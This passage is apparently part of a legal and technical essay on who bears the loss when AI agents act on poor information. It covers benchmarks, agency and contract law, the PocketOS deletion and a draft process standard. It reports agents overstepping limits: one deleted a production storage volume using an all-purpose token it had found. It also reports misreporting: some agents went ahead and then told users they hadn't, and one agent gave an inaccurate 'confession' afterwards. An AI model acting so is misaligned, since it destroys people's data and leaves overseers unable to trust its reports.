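The drop is steep partly because each task had three to five gaps, and missing one meant failing the task. Even so, the GPT models resolved fewer than 30% of the gaps in either kind of task, usually because they made assumptions and carried on. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't been trained on.

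### Information that agents see but don't use

An agent can look up everything it needs and still ignore the results. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, some reasons to stop, such as a failed tool or conflicting records, appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures in these cases, a tool had already returned the warning sign and the agent went ahead anyway.

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 failed runs in which GPT-5-mini operated everyday apps such as email and shopping. In 11 of them, the agent had never obtained the information it needed. For example, it deleted a payment card from one app and assumed that no other app had stored it. In another 10, the agent acted against information already in its record of the session. This was more likely when the information had appeared many steps earlier or in the middle of a long response. Of 30 failed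 runs on simulated household tasks, the agent had never obtained the needed information in 8 and acted against information it already had in 20.

Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that reviews each proposed change before the first agent makes it. The reviewer can look up missing facts and point out evidence the first agent overlooked, but it doesn't offer opinions. With the reviewer and a short instruction to explore first, GPT-5-mini's success rate on the harder app tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 10.8 points. By contrast, having GPT-5-mini criticize its own proposals lowered its score on the easier tasks from 63.7% to 60.1%. Stronger models may gain less from this kind of help. When Lin and colleagues added software that collects and organizes evidence before each action, GLM-5.2 in ZCode improved by 16.2 points, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6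 Sol improved by no more than one point.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left the complete solution to each task where the agent could find it. In the app tasks, gpt-oss-120b read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs, but used it in 0.5%. On general computer tasks, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning came across a solution file in about 80% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%.

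The researchers describe this as a lack of curiosity. An agent might also have a good reason to leave such a file alone, since using an unexplained answer key can look like cheating. But just reading the file counted as using it, and in runs where gpt-oss-120b found the file, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at higher effort. This suggests that it often failed to consider the file at all. The equivalent for a purchasing agent would be a note in the parts folder saying that the engineers are about to replace the specification. The agent wasn't looking for the note, but it bears directly on the order.

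### Obstacles that agents don't report

A principal can sometimes fix a badly informed decision if the agent admits what it couldn't find out. If a purchasing agent couldn't open the current specification and ordered from an old copy, telling the manufacturer could let it cancel the order in time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore checked both what agents did and what they told the user. When the right response was to decline, agents declined and said so in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they declined without clearly telling the user, and in 19.7% they simply went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, they went ahead and then claimed they hadn't.

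The last group is small but the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. Of the runs where the agent should have declined to change something, 10.1% of GPT-5.1's and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's fell into this group. Kimi K2.5 was the most likely to hold back without a clear explanation, in 37.6% of runs. That does no immediate harm, but a user who thinks a payment went through may miss a deadline.

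### How far the results apply to real work

The companies, customers and records in these tests are fictional, and the researchers chose cases in which a lookup matters. A manufacturer therefore can't infer from a figure such as 37.0% what share of its own agent's orders would be uninformed. Most real orders may be routine, while real records are often messier than invented ones.

The results also depend on who decides which facts an agent needs. Lin and colleagues had two people independently review 120 of their cases. The reviewers agreed with each other on whether a fact was necessary 93% of the time, and on whether the agent had established it 87% of the time. In a separate check of 300 actions by agents, human reviewers overruled the scoring program only five times. These checks are good evidence that the scoring is consistent, but all the reviewers belonged to the research team. The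 benchmark also treats every listed fact as essential, however burdensome it is to check and however little is at stake, so it counts some omissions that a court applying a negligence standard would excuse.

These studies compare agents with a list of requirements rather than with human employees, so they don't measure how often people skip the same checks. A busy receptionist might also take a patient's word for a Gold membership. A high rate of skipped checks therefore doesn't by itself show that agents are less careful than the staff they replace.

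Newer models may already do much better on some of these tasks. The newest Claude and GPT models did much better in Zhao and colleagues' test with two matching reservations, but only when something hinted at the second reservation.

Logs also can't show what an agent relied on, and examining the model's internal states doesn't yet reveal it either. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, compared the internal states of Llama-3.1-70B when it answered the same question ten times. The model behaved more consistently when its states partway through were similar across runs, but those states looked much the same whether it was usually right or consistently wrong.

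A deployer can also test whether an agent relies on a record by copying a case, changing that record so that the action is no longer justified, and running the agent again, as Lin and colleagues did. If the purchasing agent places the same order after the specification in the test database has changed, it wasn't relying on the specification, even if the log shows that it opened the file.

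## Who bears the loss when an authorized agent acts on poor information?

After the purchasing agent orders from the old specification, the manufacturer has paid the supplier $20,000 and is $8,000 worse off. The manufacturer bears that loss unless it can cancel the order or make someone else pay. Its chances of canceling depend partly on whether the agent had authority to place the order, which depends on what the agent knew.

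### How ignorance can end an agent's authority

American courts take much of their agency law from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes court decisions. Under the second Restatement (1958), an agent is authorized to do only what it can reasonably infer that the principal wants, given the facts it "knows or should know" when it acts. The third also links authority to knowledge. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wishes it to act that way. Open Casebook quotes a companion section under which authority can also cover steps the principal never mentioned, depending on what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act.

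A general permission to spend up to $50,000 therefore doesn't settle whether a human buyer had authority to place a particular order. If the current specification was in a database that buyers were supposed to read, a buyer who didn't read it could hardly have reasonably believed that the company wanted the old part. If the engineers had told nobody about the change, the same order would have been authorized. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree.

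A human agent who exceeds this authority may have to cover the resulting loss. In the overnight mail example, Riedl and Desai conclude that the assistant who overspent would owe the principal the extra $50. An AI agent has no assets, so the principal has to look for a person or company to sue.

### Why the supplier can usually enforce the order

Even if the agent had no actual authority, its apparent authority may bind the manufacturer. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes it has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. The supplier received an ordinary order from an account the manufacturer had set up, and couldn't see the manufacturer's specifications. The rule leaves the risk with the company that chose the agent and could have restricted the account.

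All of this is settled for human agents, but it applies to software only by analogy. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent agrees to act under the principal's control. Software can't agree to anything, and a comment in the third Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and advise against imposing its rules directly on software. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the manufacturer probably can't argue about authority, because the agent's mistake would count as the manufacturer's own.

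A statute reaches much the same result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law enacted by every state except New York, which has a separate law on electronic signatures and records. The Act allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed it. Individuals can avoid the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The manufacturer can't use this rule because it isn't an individual. A consumer might not be able to either if their own AI agent made the mistake, since the rule covers errors "made by the individual".

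The manufacturer could also argue that it ordered by mistake. English and Singaporean courts cancel a contract for one side's mistake only if the mistake concerns a term of the contract. In *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats he thought were old, and the court held that this belief alone wouldn't release him, even if the seller knew of it. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a claim over delays to a ship, thinking unloading had finished on October 13 when it had finished on October 24. The other side noticed and kept quiet, and the settlement stood. An order for an outdated part is a similar mistake, because both sides agree on which part the manufacturer is buying.

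American law is somewhat more generous, since a court may cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of a mistake in one of the contract's basic assumptions. But buyers generally bear the risk if they knew their information was limited and went ahead anyway. A manufacturer whose agent knowingly uses a nine-day-old copy is in nearly that position.

### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal?

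A company can know a fact only through someone or something that works for it. The American Law Institute quotes a federal appeals court ruling that what an agent learns while doing its job generally counts as known to the principal. In that case, a shingle maker had printed its terms of sale on the wrapping, and when roofers opened the packages, the terms bound homeowners who had never seen them. By analogy, if a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent has read a supplier's recall notice, the manufacturer can't safely argue that no human read it, though courts have yet to settle this for AI agents.

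In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when no employee on either side was involved in the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a company that traded on it. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine's staff cut off one of its programs from prices on other exchanges, and most offers disappeared from the market. The exchange then automatically sold out two customers' positions at the only prices left, which were B2C2's standing offers at about 250 times the normal rate. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

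Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known it. The court wrote that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input, so it looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. It considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until it made the trades. Otherwise a company could discover that its software was exploiting other people's mistakes and let it continue. The test was whether the programmer knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and meant to take advantage of this. According to Asia Law Network, the court found that he had no actual knowledge of the mistake.

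Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the court voted four to one to hold Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Both sides had chosen to trade automatically without reserving a right to review the results, and the majority refused to imagine what they would have said if they had met face to face. Lord Mance dissented because he thought a court should consider how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades.

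The majority's approach fits language models badly. A programmer who sets a minimum price decides in advance what the program will accept, but the developer of a language model does not decide whether a purchasing agent will check a particular specification. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this harder case, in which the same input can produce different outputs and no human supervises each decision. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They would have courts attribute that conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person.

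Part of *Quoine* does apply here, because the court considered what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract. If a deployer knows from its logs that its agent often places orders using old files, and leaves it running, a court could reasonably hold that knowledge against the deployer. This is an inference, because *Quoine* concerned exploiting another party's mistake, not carelessness.

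### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS on April 24, 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign a loss to one company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. It used an access token it had found to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, in nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at car rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

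| | What it allowed | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Routine work in staging, with no request to delete anything | Whether the volume also held live data |
| The access token | Any action in the whole account, although PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses | Whether it could do more than that |
| Railway's interface for programs | Immediate deletion on any request with a valid token | Whether a person at PocketOS wanted the deletion |

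Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks and that nothing warned him how powerful this one was. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes the first point, noting that Railway offered tokens limited to one project. Abdelwahab largely concedes the second, admitting that the process didn't make the right choice obvious, and adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same instruction had no time to undo it.

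The agent could have learned this by reading the documentation. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a request for help from another Railway customer, who deleted the wrong volume with the same command on April 13. A Railway employee replied that the documentation warned of permanent deletion. If that exchange took place before April 24, Railway also had a recent warning that the command was destroying customers' data.

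Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it produced what he calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken its safety rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating details that came from the chatbot skeptically. A model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation, which may or may not be true. The confession is also inaccurate in one respect, because the only safety rule it quotes prohibits destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent had used a different kind of command. The log of its actions is better evidence because it can show whether the agent opened the documentation or looked up the volume before deleting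 it.

Railway restored the data by April 27, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). It also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. Crane had already contacted lawyers. If the data had been lost for good, PocketOS could have argued that Railway's interface was carelessly designed and that Cursor's safeguards had failed. Railway could have replied that it had received a valid token and that PocketOS had left an all-purpose key where an agent could find it. A court would probably have divided the blame, since better work by any of the three companies would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

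Desai and Riedl expect such interfaces to prevent much of the misconduct that penalties are supposed to deter in human agents. The incident only partly supports their argument, because an interface restrains an agent only if its owner has built in the restraint.

### Careless deployment and false statements

The most general claim against a deployer is negligence. A deployer might fail to take reasonable care by giving an agent more access than it needs, leaving it without a necessary source of information, or ignoring earlier failures. These are familiar forms of carelessness, so the claim can be brought under existing law.

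An employer is liable for its employees' careless acts at work even if it chose and supervised them well. No such rule is settled for AI agents, so a claimant may have to prove that the deployer itself was careless. Negligence law in many places also restricts claims for purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship. A manufacturer that lost $8,000 would therefore have difficulty suing a model developer it had never dealt with.

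Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address a different problem. Some laws make liability depend on what a person intended, and AI agents don't have intentions as people do, so companies might escape liability by using them. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people and organizations that design, deploy or use the software to objective standards, based on how a reasonable person would have behaved. Negligence law already uses such a standard. Under their proposal, a manufacturer could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human buyer with a program.

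California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new right to compensation, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault. If California law had applied to PocketOS, none of the companies could have used the agent's independence as an excuse, but each could have blamed the others.

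When an AI system gives someone false information, that person may be able to claim for negligent misstatement, which covers financial loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after a trip. The British Columbia tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of its website against another. He received about C$650 in damages. This small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but it applied ordinary legal principles.

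On May 28, 2026, a Munich court also rejected the idea that users should check AI summaries for themselves. It held Google liable for summaries that falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams (Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German courts usually hold a search engine liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court denied Google this protection because the summaries made claims that appeared in none of the cited pages, so they were Google's own content.

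The ruling is a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop making the claims, and it awards no damages. Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno sees a trend, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under different laws, and concludes that any company now "owns" what its generative system tells the public. That conclusion is premature because the Hamm case can still be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The cases also concern statements made by AI systems, so they would help a supplier who received false information from a purchasing agent more than they would help the manufacturer whose agent relied on an old file.

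### What European product liability leaves out

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of carelessness. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. The original date was December 9, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. EU countries must write the directive into their own laws, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the Austrian government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament.

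Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data. Property and data used only for business don't count. A family may have a claim under the directive if an agent relies on an outdated list of folders and destroys their photographs, but they have none if it relies on an outdated price and buys them the wrong television, because they have lost only money. The directive also excludes the manufacturer's $8,000 and PocketOS's bookings.

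Within those limits, the directive is generous to claimants. They must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. But a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Defendants can try to rebut these presumptions. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that develops an agent for its own use.

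Stale data could itself make a product defective. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data in a navigation system, an example given in its introduction. A home care agent that gave the wrong dose because its medication feed had stopped updating might therefore be defective, though no court has ruled on this.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members disagree about reviving the directive.

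### Which rule encourages people to find out?

The economist Steven Shavell compared strict liability and negligence in a 1992 article, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It therefore has the right incentive to investigate, because it bears both the cost of investigating and all the harm from not knowing. Under negligence, the party also has the right incentive if the court treats the failure to obtain worthwhile information as negligent. If the court considers only whether the party acted reasonably on what it knew, the party has too little reason to learn more.

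The parts order illustrates this if the $8,000 loss falls on one of the manufacturer's customers. As before, there is a 10% chance that the specification has changed, and asking an engineer costs $260 and reveals 90% of changes. The table shows the manufacturer's expected cost per order.

| Rule | If it doesn't ask | If it asks | Does it pay to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $800 | $340 | Yes |
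| Negligence, judged only on what the manufacturer knew | $0 | $260 | No |
| Negligence, including the failure to ask | $800 | $260 | Yes |

Under strict liability, asking costs $260 and leaves the manufacturer to pay for $80 of expected harm. Under the last rule, the customer bears that $80 because the manufacturer took reasonable care.

Judging an AI agent's decision by what the agent knew is dangerous, because an agent that can't look up a specification will always seem to have acted sensibly. Courts that review directors and officials avoid this problem by faulting them for failing to inquire. With AI agents, courts would need to fault whoever chose the agent's tools for leaving it unable to inquire.

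Strict liability spares courts from deciding which inquiries were worth making. It also gives a company a reason to limit how many risky tasks it delegates, whereas under negligence a careful company pays nothing however often it uses its agent. But strict liability makes careful companies pay for errors that nobody could have prevented, which may discourage useful agents. It also gives the other party less reason to be careful, unless courts reduce compensation when the claimant is partly at fault. Neither rule works well against a company that can't pay. A startup with $1 million has little more financial reason to prevent a $5 million accident than a $1 million one.

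When the manufacturer's mistake costs only the manufacturer, it already has a reason to check. Liability then matters mainly for the other companies involved, which might otherwise save money at the manufacturer's expense.

### Contracts that move the loss

Those companies usually try to settle the matter by contract. Software vendors commonly exclude liability for lost profits and limit other claims to the fees the customer has paid. If a vendor charges $6,000 a year and caps its liability at that sum, the manufacturer can recover at most $6,000 of its $8,000 loss. Business customers can negotiate a higher cap, and a lower price may be fair compensation for a low cap, but consumers rarely get to bargain.

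Banks are trying to leave such losses with their customers too. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). US payment rules partly support this position. They generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether software counts as a "person" under these rules is unsettled.

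The law limits what such terms can do. The EU directive doesn't allow a manufacturer to exclude its liability to an injured person. German law generally doesn't let a company use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. A contract between a vendor and a manufacturer usually can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it, such as a worker injured by a wrong part.

### Four versions of the parts order

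Now suppose the manufacturer hires a purchasing service to run the agent, so that the principal and the deployer are different companies. Their contract requires reasonable care and caps the service's liability at $6,000, except for gross negligence. The supplier won't take the parts back, and the loss is again $8,000.

**The agent ignored a live record.** The manufacturer's database held the current specification, which the agent could have read for two cents but didn't. The supplier delivered what the agent ordered, so the manufacturer has to pay for the parts. It then has a strong claim against the service for breaking its promise of reasonable care. If the service blamed the agent, that defense would probably fail, as Air Canada's did. The manufacturer recovers $6,000 and bears the other $2,000, unless it can show gross negligence.

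The supplier had changed the part's dimensions, but its data feed still listed the old ones under that day's date. The manufacturer's agent checked the listed dimensions against the current specification, found that they matched, and placed the order. The supplier probably bears the loss, because the parts it delivered didn't match its own description. The manufacturer must complain within a reasonable time, and the supplier's terms may limit how much the manufacturer can recover. The manufacturer's case would be weaker if its agent had noticed a warning sign, such as a delivery the week before with the new dimensions.

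**The service disabled lookups to save money.** At two cents each, lookups for 10,000 orders a year would have cost $200. Because the service chose to go without them, the manufacturer doesn't need to prove anything about the agent's reasoning. A court might well call that choice grossly negligent, and then the cap wouldn't apply and the service would owe the full $8,000. If the service had clearly offered a cheaper plan without lookups and the manufacturer had chosen it, the loss would probably stay with the manufacturer. It would also stay there if the manufacturer ran the agent itself and had disabled the lookups.

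The manufacturer's engineers approved a new specification but never updated the database. The agent checked the database and ordered the old part. The manufacturer bears the whole loss, because neither the service nor the supplier had reason to know the specification had changed. A human buyer would also have had authority to place the order, since a principal who withdraws permission must tell the agent.

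| Version | Who probably bears the $8,000 | Settled law | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored live record | Service $6,000, manufacturer $2,000 | The service must keep its promise of reasonable care, and courts usually enforce caps between businesses | The agent's omission counts as the service's own failure |
| Old feed marked current | Supplier | Goods must match the seller's description | An agent may rely on a date stamp as a human buyer would |
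| Lookups disabled | Service | A company answers for its own careless decisions | Saving $200 this way is gross negligence |
| Change not passed on | Manufacturer | An agent's authority depends on what the principal has communicated | The same principle protects a company that runs an AI agent |

Losses often result from several of these failures, and the claimant must show that a particular one caused the harm. If the service had disabled lookups and the engineers had also failed to update the database, the agent would have received the old specification even with lookups enabled. The manufacturer would still bear the $8,000 loss, although the service was careless.

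## What should a process standard for AI agents require?

The purchasing service in the parts order promised "reasonable care", but neither company can tell from that phrase whether the agent had to reread the specification before ordering. A process standard could specify this in advance. Existing proposals for AI agents focus on whether the agent had permission and are less specific about what it had to find out.

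### Existing proposals

Trustees, lawyers and directors owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the people they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for building AI systems that comply with such duties. The designer defines the context in which the system will work, identifies its principals, assesses their best interests, and combines those interests if there are many principals. The system must then be loyal to those interests and exercise care by following the best practices of the field.

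Benthall and Shekman's most useful observation is that courts turn broad duties into specific ones. The duty of care for trustees, for example, includes investing in line with modern portfolio theory. For AI assistants, Benthall and Shekman list a possible duty to ask users for adequate input. A duty for purchasing agents to check a list of facts would be similarly specific.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" with four design commitments:

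1. Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
2. When a person might rely on the agent's recommendation for an important decision, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. The agent periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goals, especially in long tasks.
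4. Whoever controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The first commitment would have prevented this. A user can relax the confirmation rule by knowingly choosing an autonomous mode, but Yao wouldn't let that choice cover every legally important act.

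To apply this standard, a court only has to check whether the developer built four features, and doesn't have to judge the quality of the AI system's output. But an agent could have all four and still order the wrong part. A manager asked to confirm "$20,000 of parts" wouldn't learn that the specification was nine days old unless the request included that information. The periodic check might not help either, since an agent using an old specification is still trying to do what the manufacturer asked. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to clicking through confirmations.

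*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes a legal infrastructure for agents. An organization would register each agent to an identified legal person and write its rules both in ordinary language and as code. A separate component would test each action against the rules before the agent carried it out. The component could allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a person, or forward it to a central system that holds information the component lacks. It would then record the agent's identity, the version of the rule, the verdict, the time, and a digital fingerprint of the data the agent sent or received. Machine learning could make a verdict stricter but could never turn a denial into permission.

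Such a component could block any order based on an expired specification, but only if someone had written that rule. Blycha and colleagues concede that rules written in advance can omit something important, and list empirical testing of their design as an open question. As evidence for controls outside the model, they cite two Flinders University studies of software that restricted how models answered questions for governments. In one, covering about 12,600 responses, the software improved all four models. The other didn't test what happens when an entry in the list of approved sources expires, a case close to the problem in the parts order.

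### Official guidance

Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Organizations that follow it limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide which actions need human approval, test the agent, and train the people who use it. Limiting access reduces the damage an agent can do, but it can also prevent the agent from checking a fact. A purchasing agent, for example, needs permission to read specifications but not to edit them.

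Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that controls the input data of a high-risk AI system must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing people's credit, but not ordinary purchasing. The requirement on input data doesn't mention the data's age, though a court could well decide that an outdated record isn't relevant.

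These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### A draft standard

The draft below is a synthesis of the legal tests and experiments described so far. No court or regulator has adopted it. A consequential action would meet the standard if the following conditions held:

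1. **Facts.** The deployer has listed the facts that this type of action depends on, and the agent has added any others that the particular case makes important.
2. **Inquiry.** The agent has checked those facts as thoroughly as the stakes justify. It makes every reliable lookup that costs next to nothing, and it checks more before an action that nobody can reverse.
3. **Source and age.** Each fact concerns the right object and comes from a source that can establish it. Someone confirmed it at that source recently enough for this use.
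4. **Conflicts.** If sources disagree, the agent has resolved the conflict or reported it to a person who can decide.
5. **Unknowns.** If a critical fact is still unknown, the agent asks or doesn't act. A fact is critical if a realistic answer would make the action wrong and the harm would be hard to undo.
6. **Record.** Software outside the model has recorded what the agent observed, from which source and when.

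The second and third conditions depend on the earlier calculations about the value of an inquiry and the aging of data. A deployer would do those calculations once for each type of action and turn the results into simple limits, such as the three-day limit for asking the engineer.

The fifth condition needs an exception, because waiting can also do harm. An agent that detects an attack on a server may not have time to find out who is responsible. If so, it should take the most easily reversible step that helps, such as disconnecting the server, and report what it doesn't know.

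The first condition is the hardest to get right because a list of facts that is too short leaves gaps, and one that is too long wastes money and encourages people to ignore it. The company should add facts after failures and drop expensive checks that have never changed a decision and are unlikely to do so.

### Who has to do what

An agent can't owe legal duties, so each condition has to become someone's responsibility.

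| Party | Main duties | In the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build an agent that can look things up, ask and stop; provide logging outside the model; disclose known weaknesses | The agent rereads the specification if its stored copy has expired |
| Deployer | List the necessary facts, provide the sources, set age limits, name someone to answer questions, and act on repeated failures | The agent can read the database and knows which engineer to ask |
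| Data supplier | Show when someone last confirmed each record, label replaced versions, and correct known errors | The engineers enter the new specification, and the parts supplier updates its listed dimensions |

The data supplier may be a department of the principal's own company, as the engineers are here. A public website with no contract may owe the deployer nothing, and the deployer has to allow for that when deciding how far the agent can rely on the website's data.

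### The parts order under the draft

Suppose the agent follows the draft at 9:14 on the morning of the order. Its record might look like this:

| Fact | Source | Last confirmed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved specification | Specification database | 9:14 today | Version 7 has replaced version 6, the agent's stored copy |
| Part matches version 7 | Supplier's data sheet | 9:14 today | No, the part is 2 mm too narrow |
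| Quantity needed | Production schedule | 8:00 today | 400 |
| Spending limit | Deployer's settings | 9:14 today | $20,000 is within the $50,000 limit |

Instead of placing the order, the agent looks for a part that fits version 7. In the original example, the record would have shown only version 6, taken from the agent's nine-day-old memory. A reviewer could see that this was inadequate without knowing that the company later lost $8,000.

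An order can also meet the standard and still lose money. Suppose the database is down and the agent's copy of the specification is two days old. The specification changes once every 85 days on average, so there is about a 2.3% chance that the copy is out of date. Asking the engineer would save about $167 on average and cost $260, so the agent orders without asking. If the engineers had changed the specification the day before, the company would lose $8,000 even though the agent's decision was adequately informed.

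### Should compliance earn a presumption?

A company that follows the standard may want protection in return. Courts presume that directors decided on an informed basis, and they could presume the same about an agent's decision if its deployer met the standard. The person suing would then have to prove otherwise.

One argument for this is hindsight bias. A judge who knows that the specification changed the day before the order will find it hard to believe that a 2.3% chance was worth taking. A presumption would help, but there are other remedies. For example, a court could mix the record in with those of orders that went well and have an expert assess them without knowing the outcomes.

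The presumption would also encourage useful risks. Suppose the purchasing service earns $5 per order. Paying for one $8,000 loss would take its fees from 1,600 orders, while the manufacturer would keep all the savings from orders that went well. The service would therefore have a reason to avoid new suppliers, even cheap and promising ones, or to send every order to a human. Liability creates a similar imbalance for directors, which is one of the main reasons courts protect them.

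Clear rules would also make it easier to price the risk. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with the recommended safeguards.

The threat of lawsuits can make the companies that build and deploy an agent timid, even though the agent itself has no savings to lose and won't become timid. The low cost of lookups is a better objection to deference than the agent's lack of fear. Courts defer to directors partly because gathering more information takes time that a business may not have. A court needs no special deference to decide whether an agent should have spent two cents on a lookup.

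Montagnani and Passador (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave directors' decisions alone on the assumption that the directors made them. If a board follows an AI system that it neither understands nor questions, they argue, the rule protects "abdication" rather than discretion. They would keep the rule where AI systems assist human judgment without replacing it. A shorter, undated version, *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Passador and Montagnani), would protect only directors who can show "informed stewardship" of the systems they use. Both papers are about boards, but the objection is even stronger for a purchasing agent, because no human considers the individual order.

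Blycha and colleagues offer a partial answer, which they call "judgment written in advance". Someone who sets the prices at which a program should buy and sell shares has in effect decided on each trade. A manager who lets the agent rely on specifications up to three days old has judged how much checking is worthwhile. A court could defer to the manager's choice of three days over two, but not to the agent's application of that rule. If the agent faces a situation that the rules didn't anticipate, the court has no human judgment to defer to and should decide for itself whether the agent was adequately informed.

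A narrow rebuttable presumption therefore seems reasonable. It would apply only to claims by a principal against the deployer or developer, and only between businesses. Businesses can agree on the list of facts beforehand and adjust the price to reflect the risk. A worker injured by a wrong part hasn't agreed to any such terms, and a consumer usually can't negotiate them or interpret the logs.

A company would have to produce a complete evidence record before it could rely on the presumption. Under Delaware's rule for directors, poor records hurt the challenger. Applied to AI agents, that rule would give deployers and developers a reason to keep poor logs, since they usually control them. Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference from missing logs, which means assuming that the logs would have hurt the case of the party responsible for keeping them.

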